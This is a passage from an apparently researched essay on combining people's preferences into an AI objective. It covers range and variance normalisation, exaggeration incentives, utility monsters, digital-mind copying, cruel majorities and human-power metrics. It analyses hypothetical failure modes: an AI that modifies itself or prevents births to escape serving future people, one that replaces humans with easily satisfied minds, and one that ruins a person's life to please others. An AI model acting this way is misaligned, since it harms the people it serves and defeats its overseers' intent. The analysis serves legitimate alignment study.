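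Karni and Weymark accept the point and answer it with a value judgement about what should count. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the equivalent change in that person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst, and judge that this is the strength of preference that should count. They give several reasons, including simplicity, and concede that all of them are contentious. Another reply is that a planner's choices reveal how the planner compares people, so the comparison has a meaning. This explains what the planner is doing but doesn't show that the planner's comparison is right.

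*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) addresses the objection using a measure of utility that Franz Alt proposed in 1936. Alt started from judgements about changes, such as whether moving from a flat to a house is a bigger improvement than moving from a house to a villa. Under the axioms of the utilitarian theorems, Alt's numbers and von Neumann and Morgenstern's must coincide. Those who accept the axioms can therefore use questions about gambles to measure strength of preference too. Those who think that caution and strength of preference differ can instead treat this result as a reason to reject an axiom.

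This affects which question an AI should ask. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up numbers that describe choices between gambles, but it does not cover the satisfaction scores that Hibbard and Dolores add up.

### Equal ranges as equal weights

Range normalisation fills the gap that Harsanyi left. If *v*ᵢ is any utility function for person *i*, the rescaled version is

$$u_i(x) = \frac{v_i(x) - \min v_i}{\max v_i - \min v_i}$$

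and the AI adds these up with equal weights. Doubling Ann's numbers now has no effect, because it doubles her range as well. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism.

Karni and Weymark derive equal weights from Harsanyi's premises and one more, which they call impartiality. Suppose a change benefits Ann as much as a rise of 20 percentage points in her chance of her best outcome, harms Ben as much as a fall of 20 points in his chance of his best outcome, and affects no one else. Impartiality requires society to be indifferent to the change. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's gain is 0.2 times Ann's weight minus 0.2 times Ben's, which is zero only if their weights are equal. The same reasoning applies to every pair of people, so all the weights must be equal. The argument is short because impartiality already assumes that one person's 20 points matter as much as another's.

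Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, reached the same rule by a different argument. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no way of combining individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

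An example in Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) shows why this is too strict. One person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and α, and another gives them 0, 1 and α. If α is 0.1, the third option looks like the worst for the pair, with a total of 0.2 against 1 for each of the others. If α is 0.9, it looks like the best, with a total of 1.8. But neither person's ranking changes between the two cases, so Arrow's condition requires society's ranking to stay the same too.

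Dhillon and Mertens therefore dropped the requirement that society ignore how intense people's preferences are. Their weaker condition concerns redundant options, which everyone considers exactly as good as some lottery over the others. If people change their minds only about redundant options, society's ranking of the rest must stay the same. Their other axioms include treating everyone alike, a weak requirement that society's preference move in the same direction as a person's, and a limited form of continuity. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all of their axioms.

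Börgers and Choo's simplified version makes it easier to see how each axiom constrains the rate at which society trades one person's utility for another's. The first axiom makes that rate depend only on the preferences of the two people concerned, which rules out extra weight for unusual views. The second keeps the rate the same when people change their minds about redundant options. If people's preferences can vary enough, this rules out a lower weight for bad taste. Treating everyone alike then makes the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people, no two of them with identical preferences, and more than six times as many options as people. The last condition is no obstacle when the options are whole futures.

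None of these arguments shows that people really have equal ranges. Karni and Weymark quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

### The man who cares about the stars

People with equal utility ranges can still have very unequal influence. Suppose Arthur puts 0.9 of his range on the Milky Way having an odd number of stars and 0.1 on everyday goods such as food, health and company. Beth cares only about everyday goods. If the AI can't change the number of stars, nine-tenths of Arthur's range never affects a decision, and Beth's everyday interests count ten times as much as his. If the AI has to choose, it will move Beth 11% of the way from the worst everyday life to the best rather than move Arthur the whole way.

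This may be unfair to Arthur. If his ratings are accurate, he would accept the worst everyday life in return for a 12-percentage-point rise in the chance of an odd number, so his everyday life does matter less to him, compared with the other things he cares about, than Beth's does to her. But it doesn't follow that hunger hurts him a tenth as much as it hurts her. A more realistic example is a person who cares deeply about whether God exists or whether their ancestors died honourably, who would also lose influence over everyday matters such as what they eat.

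One remedy is to rescale ratings over only the options that the AI can choose between now. The stars are the same under all of them, so Arthur's everyday interests get the full range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this a narrow method. A broad method uses one scale across all decisions. They prove that narrow methods can lead to circular choices. Three people are enough to show how:

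| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cara | Z | X | Y |

When only two options are available, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the AI chooses by majority vote. It chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each time by two to one. Narrow rescaling also treats every decision as equally important to each person, so someone who slightly prefers blue buses would have as much say as someone in a wheelchair who can only board the red ones.

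### An option that nobody wants

Broad scales avoid the circle, but they make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Ann rates P at 1 and Q at 0, while Ben and Cara each rate P at 0 and Q at 1. Q wins by 2 to 1. Now add an option S, which Ann puts at 0 and Ben and Cara put at −10. Their ratings now stretch from −10 to 1, a range of 11, so rescaling moves P up to 10/11, or about 0.91:

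| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, before S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q, before S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| P, after S | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.82 |
| Q, after S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P now wins, although nobody wants S and nobody has changed their mind about P and Q. Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. Karni and Weymark admit that adding one person's new favourite to the list can cause a similar reversal.

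Dhillon and Mertens avoid such reversals by fixing in advance a set of options broad enough to include everyone's best and worst possible outcomes. On this view, if S belongs in the set, P was the right choice all along, and the 2 to 1 vote overstated how much Ben and Cara cared. Nobody can then swing a decision by adding options to the list. But the result still depends on those extreme outcomes. If the worst outcome in the set is lifelong torture, someone who dreads it twice as much as their neighbour will have about half as much say over ordinary matters.

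Gonczarowski and Segev rescale each person's utilities using only undominated options, meaning those for which no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Both P and Q dominate S, so S drops out of the scaling and Q wins again. But one person's slight preference for an option that the other two find horrible can reverse this result. If Ann rates S at 1.1, slightly above P, then S is her favourite and nothing dominates it. Including S stretches Ben's and Cara's scales again, and P beats Q by 2.73 to 2.

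### Other ways to set the unit

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think equalising ranges is a mistake, because a range depends only on a person's highest and lowest ratings. They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's ratings from their mean. They are mainly interested in weighing rival moral theories, but the problem has the same form for people.

Suppose Dan sorts 100 possible futures into 50 good ones, which he rates 1, and 50 bad ones, which he rates 0. Eve rates one future 1 and another 0, then rates half of the remaining 98 at 0.45 and the other half at 0.55. When they disagree about which of two futures among those 98 is better, range normalisation gives Dan's view ten times the weight of Eve's. Variance normalisation reduces this to about 1.7 times.

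The argument starts from a principle of "equal say". A person who gives identical ratings has no influence, so we can measure a person's influence by how far their list of ratings is from the nearest list of identical numbers. Equal influence then means equal variance if we treat the ratings as coordinates and measure the distance in a straight line, or equal range if we measure it by the largest gap in any single rating. MacAskill and his co-authors find the straight line more natural, but admit that it is not obviously the correct measure. Their second argument, based on voting power, supports equal variance but not equal range.

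Normalizing by variance requires a weight for each option, such as the probability that the AI will face it. These weights can help with far-fetched options. If S gets the same weight as P and Q, P still wins, but if S gets a weight of one in a thousand, Q wins. But normalizing by variance helps Arthur little. If an odd number of stars is as likely as an even one, and a good everyday life is independently as likely as a bad one, Beth's everyday interests still count about nine times as much as his.

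Other methods replace the worst outcome with a less extreme baseline. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has considered two of these. Mean-max normalisation puts a person's average option at 0 and their best at 1. MacAskill and his co-authors object that it treats two people differently when their utilities are mirror images. Suppose Frank rates nine options 1 and one option 0, while Grace rates nine options 0 and one option 1. Frank's average is 0.9, so stretching the gap between his average and his best option to 1 multiplies his utilities by ten. Grace's average is 0.1, so her utilities grow by only a ninth, and Frank gets nine times as much weight as she does.

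Random-dictator normalisation puts 0 at the utility a person could expect if the AI picked someone at random and did whatever that person liked best. An option that is nobody's favourite, like S, has no effect on the scale. But the method favours people with popular tastes. In a town where 999 people want Q and one wants P, Q would win anyway, and the method widens its lead. Each of the 999 can already expect 0.999, so the method multiplies their utilities by 1,000 but barely scales up the other person's.

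Calibration chooses a familiar change and gives it the same value for everyone, instead of using extremes or averages to set the scale. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber defended a version of this in 2021, in which a little extra consumption at the poverty line counts equally whoever gets it. If we give both Arthur and Beth 1 for moving from the worst everyday life to the best, their everyday interests count the same. But an odd number of stars is then worth 9 to Arthur. If the AI ever became able to change the number, his wish would outweigh moving eight people like Beth from the worst everyday life to the best. Ratings no longer have a ceiling, so the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster is possible again. Calibration also gives the wrong weight to people with unusually strong or weak feelings about the reference change. For example, a monk who hardly minds hunger would have his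 other wishes count enormously.

With S on the list, the methods give these weights to Ann's preference for P over Q and to Ben and Cara's combined preference for Q over P:

| Method | Ann, for P | Ben and Cara, for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, all options | 1.00 | 0.18 | P |
| Range, undominated options only | 1.00 | 2.00 | Q |
| Variance, equal weight on each option | 2.12 | 0.40 | P |
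| Variance, one-in-a-thousand weight on S | 2.00 | 3.33 | Q |
| Mean-max | 1.50 | 0.50 | P |
| Random dictator | 1.50 | 6.00 | Q |
| Calibration, if the original numbers share a unit | 1.00 | 2.00 | Q |

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that, if utility only represents preferences, the only way to compare people's utilities is by how far each person is between their worst and best outcomes. He thought that such comparisons had no ethical authority, and concluded that well-being can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that this range method is clearly not the only possible one. They are right, since every method in the table except calibration uses only people's preferences and a list of options, sometimes with probabilities attached. But this doesn't help the AI's builders much, because people's preferences don't determine which of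 these methods to use.

### Exaggeration

So far we have assumed that the AI knows what people want. If it relies on what they say, range normalisation rewards exaggeration. Suppose Ben's honest ratings are 1 for a library, 0.8 for a park and 0 for a road. If he expects a close contest between the library and the park, he should rate the park 0, because his preference for the library over the park then counts for 1 instead of 0.2. If everybody does this, all the ratings become 0 or 1, and the AI only counts how many people approve of each option.

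A model that predicts what Ben really wants could detect the lie, but it could not correct for a change in Ben himself. If he joins a movement that teaches him to hate the park sincerely, an accurate model will reflect that hatred, and his influence on this choice will rise fivefold. If the AI regularly relearns people's values, every such movement has a reason to recruit.

Variance normalisation weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. In a large population, if Ben thinks every pair of options is equally likely to be in close contention, he does best by rating them honestly. Under range normalisation, he would do better to round the park up to 1. But if he knows the road has no chance, he gains by lying about the park under either method. Handing the decision to a person picked at random would make lying pointless, because a lie could only lose the liar their own favourite. But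 it would also ignore everyone's second choices, so a park that everybody likes almost as much as their favourite might never get built.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries come with agreed probabilities, which real decisions lack. Suppose Ann and Ben jointly own an orchard and support rival candidates in an election, and each is 90% sure that their own candidate will win. To each of them, the whole orchard is worth 1, half is worth 0.8, and none is worth 0. Both would rather bet the whole orchard on the election than split it, since each expects 0.9 from the bet. If the AI gives each candidate an even chance, it expects the bet to give each of them only 0.5, less than the 0.8 from splitting.

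Philippe Mongin called agreements like this spurious unanimity, because Ann and Ben want the same thing for incompatible reasons. As Brandl explains, Mongin also proved a related result in 1995. Suppose people have different beliefs and different utility functions, and a rational society must follow every unanimous preference, including spurious ones. Then the society's preferences have to match those of a single member, who is effectively a dictator.

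The average bounded utility objective avoids this problem because people's models only rate futures and the AI supplies the probabilities. It will therefore split the orchard against both owners' wishes. Brandl's rule, which averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, also splits the orchard. Under his rule, society must still follow a unanimous preference when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Limiting the requirement to those cases seems sensible, although an AI that overrules everyone needs to be right about the facts.

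Beliefs can also affect the ratings. Suppose a man believes that burial rites decide what happens to the soul. Touring a possible future won't show him what happens to souls, so his rating of that future still depends on his belief. The AI can replace his forecast of an election without changing his ratings, but to replace his belief about burial rites, it would have to ask how he would rate the future if he believed something else.

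### Where the axioms run out

Each theorem turns a disagreement about the result into one about an axiom. Gonczarowski and Segev show that the axioms for two rules may differ by only a phrase. One of their axioms requires that removing options not change how the remaining ones compare, provided that everyone's best outcome and worst undominated outcome stay the same. If we change "worst undominated outcome" to "worst outcome" and keep the other axioms, we get relative utilitarianism, and P beats Q. Gonczarowski and Segev do not claim that their axioms are the only reasonable ones or even the best. A further theorem could decide between the two versions only by adding another axiom, and anyone who disliked the result could reject that axiom.

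Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed set of people. For a fixed set, the sum and the average of their utilities always favour the same action, because dividing every total by the same *n* doesn't change their order. The sum and the average can favour different actions when an AI's actions affect how many people will exist, and Harsanyi's premises don't specify whose preferences to count in that case.

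## Thought experiments about utility monsters, cruel wishes and new people

Robert Nozick proposed the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monster. Suppose ten villagers and a monster have ten sacks of grain to last the winter. Each sack gives a villager 1 unit of utility but gives the monster 100. Total utility is 10 if each villager gets a sack and 1,000 if the monster gets them all, so maximizing the total means letting the villagers starve.

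If utilities run from 0 to 1, the villagers keep their grain. Suppose each of the ten villagers rates a winter with a sack at 0.8 and a winter without one at 0.2, while the monster rates having all ten sacks at 1 and having none at 0. Feeding the villagers gives a sum of 8, and feeding the monster gives a sum of 3. The monster's rating can't rise by more than 1, so it can outweigh other people only if their losses add up to less than 1. It could still take 0.09 from each of ten villagers, or a tiny amount from each of eight billion people.

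The cap works by leaving out how much the monster really gains, which has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds that run on computers and could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They list three problems with giving every agent an equal say. It may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. It leaves out the feelings by which we usually judge how badly someone wants something. And it gives powerful agents no more say than weak ones, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate. Weights based on bargaining power would solve the last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think they come dangerously close to "might makes right".

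### A monster made of many minds

The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but it is easy to imagine millions of good lives, which together can outweigh everyone else just as that one life would. Capping each individual's utility at 1 completely blocks some of the routes to superhuman welfare that Shulman and Bostrom describe, because a mind that feels more intense pleasure than any human, or has stronger preferences, still can't rate its life above 1.

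Copying a mind gets around the cap on each rating, because every copy adds a new rating. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly, and a digital mind may be far cheaper to keep alive than a human. A designer could also build a mind whose preferences are easy to satisfy, such as one that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a particular red button once. Such a mind might rate its life at 1 forever.

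*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the paper for conflating one being that outweighs humans with many beings that outweigh them collectively. This distinction is crucial for a bounded objective because bounding each being's utility prevents only the first case.

Suppose ten people rate their lives at 0.5. An AI creates ninety minds that rate theirs at 1, and uses up so many resources that the first ten fall to 0. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Even eleven new minds would be enough to raise it, since 11/21 is about 0.52. If *n* people have an average rating of *a*, the AI can reduce them all to 0 and still raise the average if it creates more than *na*/(1 − *a*) minds that rate their lives at 1. For eight billion people at 0.5, it would need more than eight billion new minds.

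A fast mind might count as more than one person even if it is never copied. Dolores wanted to average over time as well as over people. If the AI gives equal weight to every year that someone experiences, a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain counts a thousand times as much. Averaging over calendar years would prevent this, but it would also count a thousand years of misery in that mind as a single year.

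Averaging utilities avoids one problem with summing them. If an AI creates ninety people at 0.4 alongside an existing ten at 0.5, the sum rises from 5 to 41, although everyone new is worse off than the original ten. This is a small version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, in which a huge population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a small one with excellent lives. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.41, so an averaging AI would not create the ninety. But if the original ten are miserable, at 0.1, the same AI would count creating ten more miserable people at 0.2 as an improvement, because the average rises to 0.15.

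### Who is on the list

Hibbard avoids the problem of the ninety minds by fixing the list of people when the AI makes its plans, so that it has no motive to create people who are easier to please. Dolores raised the same worry about barely sapient "happy monsters" that report maximum happiness and a Dr Evil who makes billions of clones of himself. The answer in that thread was that an action must be best both for all the minds the AI can foresee and for all the minds alive now.

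Five options show how differently these rules work:

| Option | Ten present people | New minds | Average, present people | Average, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 each | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Help present people only | 0.8 each | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replace present people | 0 each | 90 at 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Share | 0.7 each | 90 at 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Spend all new wealth on new minds | 0.5 each | 990 at 1 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

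An AI that averages over everyone chooses the last option, and one with a fixed list chooses the second. Under the LessWrong rule, read literally, no option is acceptable, not even doing nothing, because none comes first in both columns. A softer version might only require that present people end up no worse off than if the AI had done nothing. This rules out replacing them, but the AI then picks the last option, and present people get nothing from the new wealth.

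Using a fixed list of people also has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we only have duties to people who already exist, we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Hibbard's version is less harsh, because present people tour the future and can give it a low rating if their descendants are suffering, but that suffering then counts only as far as present people care about it.

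The list also has to change as people are born and die. The LessWrong post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* considers an AI that always serves whoever exists when it makes a decision. Suppose everyone alive today wants to keep a forest, and the AI predicts that the next generation will want to build a city there. The AI would then satisfy its present objective better by preventing those births, or by modifying itself now so that it never serves the next generation. Hibbard suggests letting the current members decide by consensus whom to add, so that new kinds of beings can join if they deserve it, but the members would have a reason to keep out anyone who would outvote them.

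The average also needs a rule for deaths. If the AI left the dead out, it could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die. With five people at 0.9 and five at 0.3, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 once the second five died. Hibbard instead counts the dead as 0, which would lower the average to 0.45. This zero applies only to people who are dead at the moment of rating. When present selves do the rating, they are all alive and can judge a future in which they die, so the zero matters only if the AI also judges futures from later points of view, which Hibbard's book goes on to consider. The rule then treats every life rated above 0 as better than death, so a dying man who rates another month of pain at 0.1 has to live through it, even if he would rather die.

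Dolores would rate a person's death using the model of that person as they are now, so a suicide that the person wants can raise the AI's score. This rule would grant the wish to die both to a dying man and to a woman whose despair would have lifted within weeks.

Sharing votes is another possible answer to Dr Evil. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could copy themselves, societies might require anyone who makes copies to share their own voting power with them. A billion clones would then have one vote between them. But each clone may have a life of its own, and if the clones can suffer, the AI would give their combined suffering only as much weight as one person's.

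Shulman and Bostrom also describe a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would think this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might think it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. But a fixed-list AI would give humans everything, and an AI that averages over everyone would give humans nothing if their share could support enough extra minds. Maximising either average misses a plan that does very well on both, so the builders would have to add the compromise separately.

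### Nine people against one

Maximizing the average can lead an AI to do something terrible even if it creates no new people. Suppose nine villagers rate their lives at 0.5, and a tenth, Tom, rates his at 0.8. The nine hate Tom. If the AI ruined his life, his rating would fall to 0, and each of theirs would rise to 0.7. The average would rise from 0.53 to 0.63, so the AI would ruin Tom's life. Having people's present selves rate the outcomes wouldn't prevent this, because the nine already want it.

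The cap on ratings makes things worse for Tom. It stops a utility monster from outweighing a village, but it also means Tom's loss can never count for more than 1, however much he suffers. If a million people hated him, a gain of one millionth each would be enough to offset it.

Hibbard gives extra weight to the dissatisfied by averaging *f*(*u*) instead of *u*, where *f* is a function that keeps rising but flattens out. He compares this to progressive taxation. He doesn't choose a particular function, but *f*(*u*) = log₂(1 + *u*) meets his conditions and still runs from 0 to 1. He also considers maximising the lowest rating, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Another possibility is to multiply the ratings, as the mathematician John Nash did with people's gains in his theory of bargaining. The table compares these rules, with a third column in which Tom falls only to 0.04:

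| Rule | Tom left alone | Tom falls to 0 | Tom falls to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.530 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Average of log₂(1 + *u*) | 0.611 | 0.689 | 0.695 |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Product | 0.00156 | 0.00000 | 0.00161 |

The logarithm does not protect Tom. A more sharply curved function can, but only against a small number of enemies. With *f*(*u*) = log(1 + 100*u*)/log 101, fourteen enemies outweigh Tom's loss, though nine do not. Under every function that meets Hibbard's conditions, enough enemies will outweigh his loss, since it is finite and each new enemy adds the same gain.

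The minimum rule protects Tom from any number of enemies. But suppose one villager, Una, is inconsolable. She rates her life at 0.10, and nothing the AI does can raise that above 0.11. The rule would let everyone else fall from 0.9 to 0.2 to give her that extra hundredth. She is the opposite of the usual utility monster, because she takes everything by gaining so little. Hibbard rejects the rule partly because of people like her and partly because no society helps only its least contented member. The rule also fails when people die. If the dead count as 0, a single death fixes the minimum at 0 whatever the AI does. If the AI leaves the dead out, it can raise the minimum by letting Una die.

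The product rule protects Tom only from complete ruin. If he keeps a rating of 0.04, the product is slightly higher than before, and the AI goes ahead. The rule also depends on where each person's scale starts, whereas a sum ranks the options the same way wherever the scales start. If 0.1 is added to every rating in the original example, the product is 0.0134 for ruining Tom completely and 0.0091 for leaving him alone. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural zero, so people's preferences don't determine which result is right. Small differences near zero also have a large effect on the product. Raising one person's rating from 0.01 to 0.02 offsets halving another's from 1 to 0.5, even though the first difference may be no more than an error in the model.

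Using a rule other than the sum also means overruling people when they all agree about a risk. Suppose two people can either have a utility of 0.4 each or flip a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the flip, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. An AI following the minimum rule or the product rule would reject it, because one person is certain to end up with 0. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a fair outcome matters more than what both people want before the flip.

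Rawls argued that people should choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it, and that this supports special concern for the worst off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that people in that situation should maximise expected utility, and that maximising the minimum utility leads to absurd decisions. But Harsanyi's reasoning can be used against Tom. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten villagers has an expected utility of 0.63 if the AI ruins Tom and 0.53 if it doesn't. These are the villagers' average utilities, which still count their cruel wishes.

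### Bob and the billions

Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes a different way for one person to gain control. The AI he considers adds up people's utility functions after rescaling them to have the same variance, instead of the same range. One person, Bob, wants only one outcome and considers all the others equally bad. Cederborg argues that Bob would outvote billions of ordinary people, even if they all considered his outcome the worst possible.

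If all *N* options have the same weight, Bob's ratings, one 1 and *N* − 1 zeros, have a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. Rescaling it to 1 multiplies his ratings by about √*N*. Someone who rates half the options 1 and half 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rescaling only doubles their ratings. With a million options, choosing Bob's favourite adds about 1,000 to his rescaled rating and takes at most 2 from each such opponent's, so he can outvote almost 500 of them. To outvote eight billion, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. That is not many for an AI that can choose among all possible futures or all possible designs for its own successor.

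Scaling by range has a good reason behind it: on a 0-to-1 scale, Bob's favourite is worth only 1, and he counts as one person. Scaling by variance looked better in the case of Dan and Eve, where it gave more say to someone who uses the middle of the scale, but it becomes dangerous when the list of options is very long.

Cederborg's wider argument does apply to bounded averages. He imagines Steve, an ordinary person whose preferences go into an AI along with those of billions of others. The AI's preferences about Steve matter most to him, because a clever AI will find ways to satisfy them. If the AI takes those preferences from the whole group, Steve has almost no influence over them. Cederborg concludes that each person needs meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, and that an AI built to do what a group wants cannot give them that influence.

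Tom's case supports Cederborg, but averaging does better than some of the other rules he attacks. In one of his examples, 51% of people would mildly enjoy seeing the AI hurt the other 49%, and any rule that always follows the majority would require the AI to hurt them. Suppose there are 100 people, the 51 would gain 0.01 each, and the 49 would lose 0.5 each. Total utility would fall by about 24, so an averaging AI would refuse. It would hurt the victims only if the people who enjoyed it were numerous enough, or enjoyed it enough, compared with the number of victims.

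### Leaving out wishes about other people

An obvious reply is that the AI shouldn't count cruel wishes. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories of well-being exclude sadistic or malevolent preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi would go further and exclude all "external" preferences, those about things outside a person's own life, from a society's utility function. If the AI ignores the pleasure that Tom's enemies take in his ruin, their utilities stay at 0.5, the sum falls from 5.3 to 4.5, and he is safe.

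But the AI only has a number from each model, and can't tell how much of that number comes from hatred. It would need to know more, such as how the villagers would rate the same future if they didn't know what had happened to Tom. The exclusion also doesn't help if the nine simply want Tom's house. They would then gain from his ruin without wishing him harm, and an AI maximizing the average would still sacrifice him.

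Excluding every external preference removes kind preferences as well as cruel ones. A mother's wish that strangers' children have enough to eat would not count. This matters a great deal if the AI averages over a fixed list of people, because future people are then protected only by the concern of people alive now, which the exclusion removes. A rule that excluded only malicious preferences would keep that concern, but someone would have to decide what counts as malice. People disagree, for example, about whether wanting a murderer to suffer in prison is malice or justice.

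Some hatred might disappear without any such rule. Harsanyi would base a person's utility on informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Correcting the villagers' mistakes would save Tom if they hate him because they wrongly think he poisoned their well, but not if they just enjoy his misery.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a way to remove preferences about other people and then bring the harmless ones back. Let *x*ᵢ stand for person *i*'s own experiences and *x*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. In simplified notation, she replaces each person's utility function with

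$$\tilde u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \max_{x'} u_i(x_i, x')$$

which gives the utility that person *i* would have if everyone else's experiences were exactly as *i* wished. Tom's enemies now get 0.7 whether or not the AI ruins him, so they gain nothing from his ruin. People's representatives bargain with these rewritten functions first. They then bargain again with the original ones, but nobody has to accept less than the first round gave them. Kindness counts again in the second round, and Tom's enemies can't push him below what he already has.

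This is more careful than a ban on external preferences, but it replaces averaging with bargaining and also has a gap. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that someone might want an experience that includes a perfect simulation of their enemy suffering. The simulation would be part of that person's own experience, which the formula leaves alone. Kosoy hoped a different mathematical framework could deal with this, but said it was unclear whether it would.

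### How much weight an invented case can bear

Dolores claimed that a bounded average protects against utility monsters. The example of the ninety satisfied minds refutes this as a general claim, even if nobody ever builds such minds, because the result follows from the formula. Examples of this kind can't show how often the problem would arise. That depends on facts about people, such as whether villagers really gain 0.2 or 0.001 from a neighbour's ruin.

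Very unlikely cases that one could ignore in ordinary life can matter for an AI that maximises an objective, because it searches a huge number of options for the one with the highest score. A mistake that affects one option in a billion may determine which option it chooses. For a thought experiment to apply in practice, though, the AI must be able to carry out that option, and people's real ratings must resemble the ones the thought experiment assumes.

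Our reactions to such cases can mislead us too. If Parfit is right that we can't imagine a life millions of times better than ours, our horror at Nozick's monster is weak evidence about whether such a being should get the grain. Cederborg also warns that intuitions formed in one setting may fail in another. Majority rule seems safe in elections partly because a majority that oppressed half the country would risk a civil war. A powerful AI could remove that risk, and with it that reason to think majority rule is safe.

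### Agreed norms and human power

Some researchers think adding up preferences is itself the mistake. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. An AI that allocates hospital beds, for instance, would follow agreed rules about medical need. It wouldn't count any pleasure the other patients would get from seeing Tom go without a bed, and Tom would be unlikely to agree to a rule that allowed this.

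A defender of averaging can answer that people will also disagree about the norms, and something has to settle those disagreements. If everyone must agree, the result depends heavily on what happens when they don't. Cederborg examines a proposal in which delegates for all of humanity negotiate, and if talks fail, one delegate picked at random decides. One delegate represents Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The others make concessions to avoid even a small chance that Bill's delegate will decide, and the more harm Bill wants to do, the more they concede. Allowing only changes that leave nobody worse off doesn't work either, because among billions of people every action, including doing nothing, is worse for someone. Babies and people not yet born can't negotiate, though an average can at least include a parent's rating on a baby's behalf. Still, these are problems with particular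 ways of reaching agreement, and a society could agree on limited rules for a hospital without settling what should happen to the whole future.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, drop the attempt to find out what people want. They argue that preferences change and that nobody can identify them with certainty. Their AI instead considers many goals a person might have and estimates the probability *V* that the person could achieve each one. A person's power, in bits, is

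$$W = \log_2 X, \qquad X = \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where *g* is a possible goal, and an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable choices. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 2 and one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has *X* = 4 × (½)² = 1 and no power. Because *V* is a probability, it stays between 0 and 1, which Heitzig and Potham say avoids domination by utility monsters.

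At each moment, the AI's score is

$$U = -\left(\sum_{h} X_h^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta}$$

where *h* is a person, ξ is at least 1, and η is greater than 1. Taking away someone's last bit of power costs far more than taking one bit from someone with plenty. The AI maximises this "softly", choosing better actions more often without always taking the one that looks best. Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to follow orders, keep its commitments and avoid irreversible changes, and they cautiously suggest that it may be safer than one that maximises utility directly.

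Suppose Tom and his nine enemies can each achieve eight goals with certainty, and the AI could raise each enemy to sixteen goals by leaving Tom with one. With ξ = 1, this would raise the sum in the brackets from 1.25 to 1.56, which lowers the score, so the AI refuses. With fifteen enemies, the sum would fall from 2 to 1.94, so the AI goes ahead. Tom is safer if his enemies want to leave him with no control at all. If sixteen outcomes are equally likely and he can't affect which one he gets, his *X* is 1/16, and it takes more than 250 enemies to outweigh him. Tom's term in the sum grows without limit as his *X* approaches 0, so no fixed number of enemies is always enough to outweigh him, unlike under Hibbard's weighting.

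A defender of averaging can reply that people also care about which goals they can reach. If Tom only wants to live near his daughter, sixteen other possibilities would give him four bits of power but would be a poor substitute. The count also depends on how the AI divides the future into goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that treating every state of the world as a goal would behave badly when the world model becomes more detailed. The AI also still has to model people, since it has to predict how each person would act if they had a given goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops a similar design, also assumes a model of this kind.

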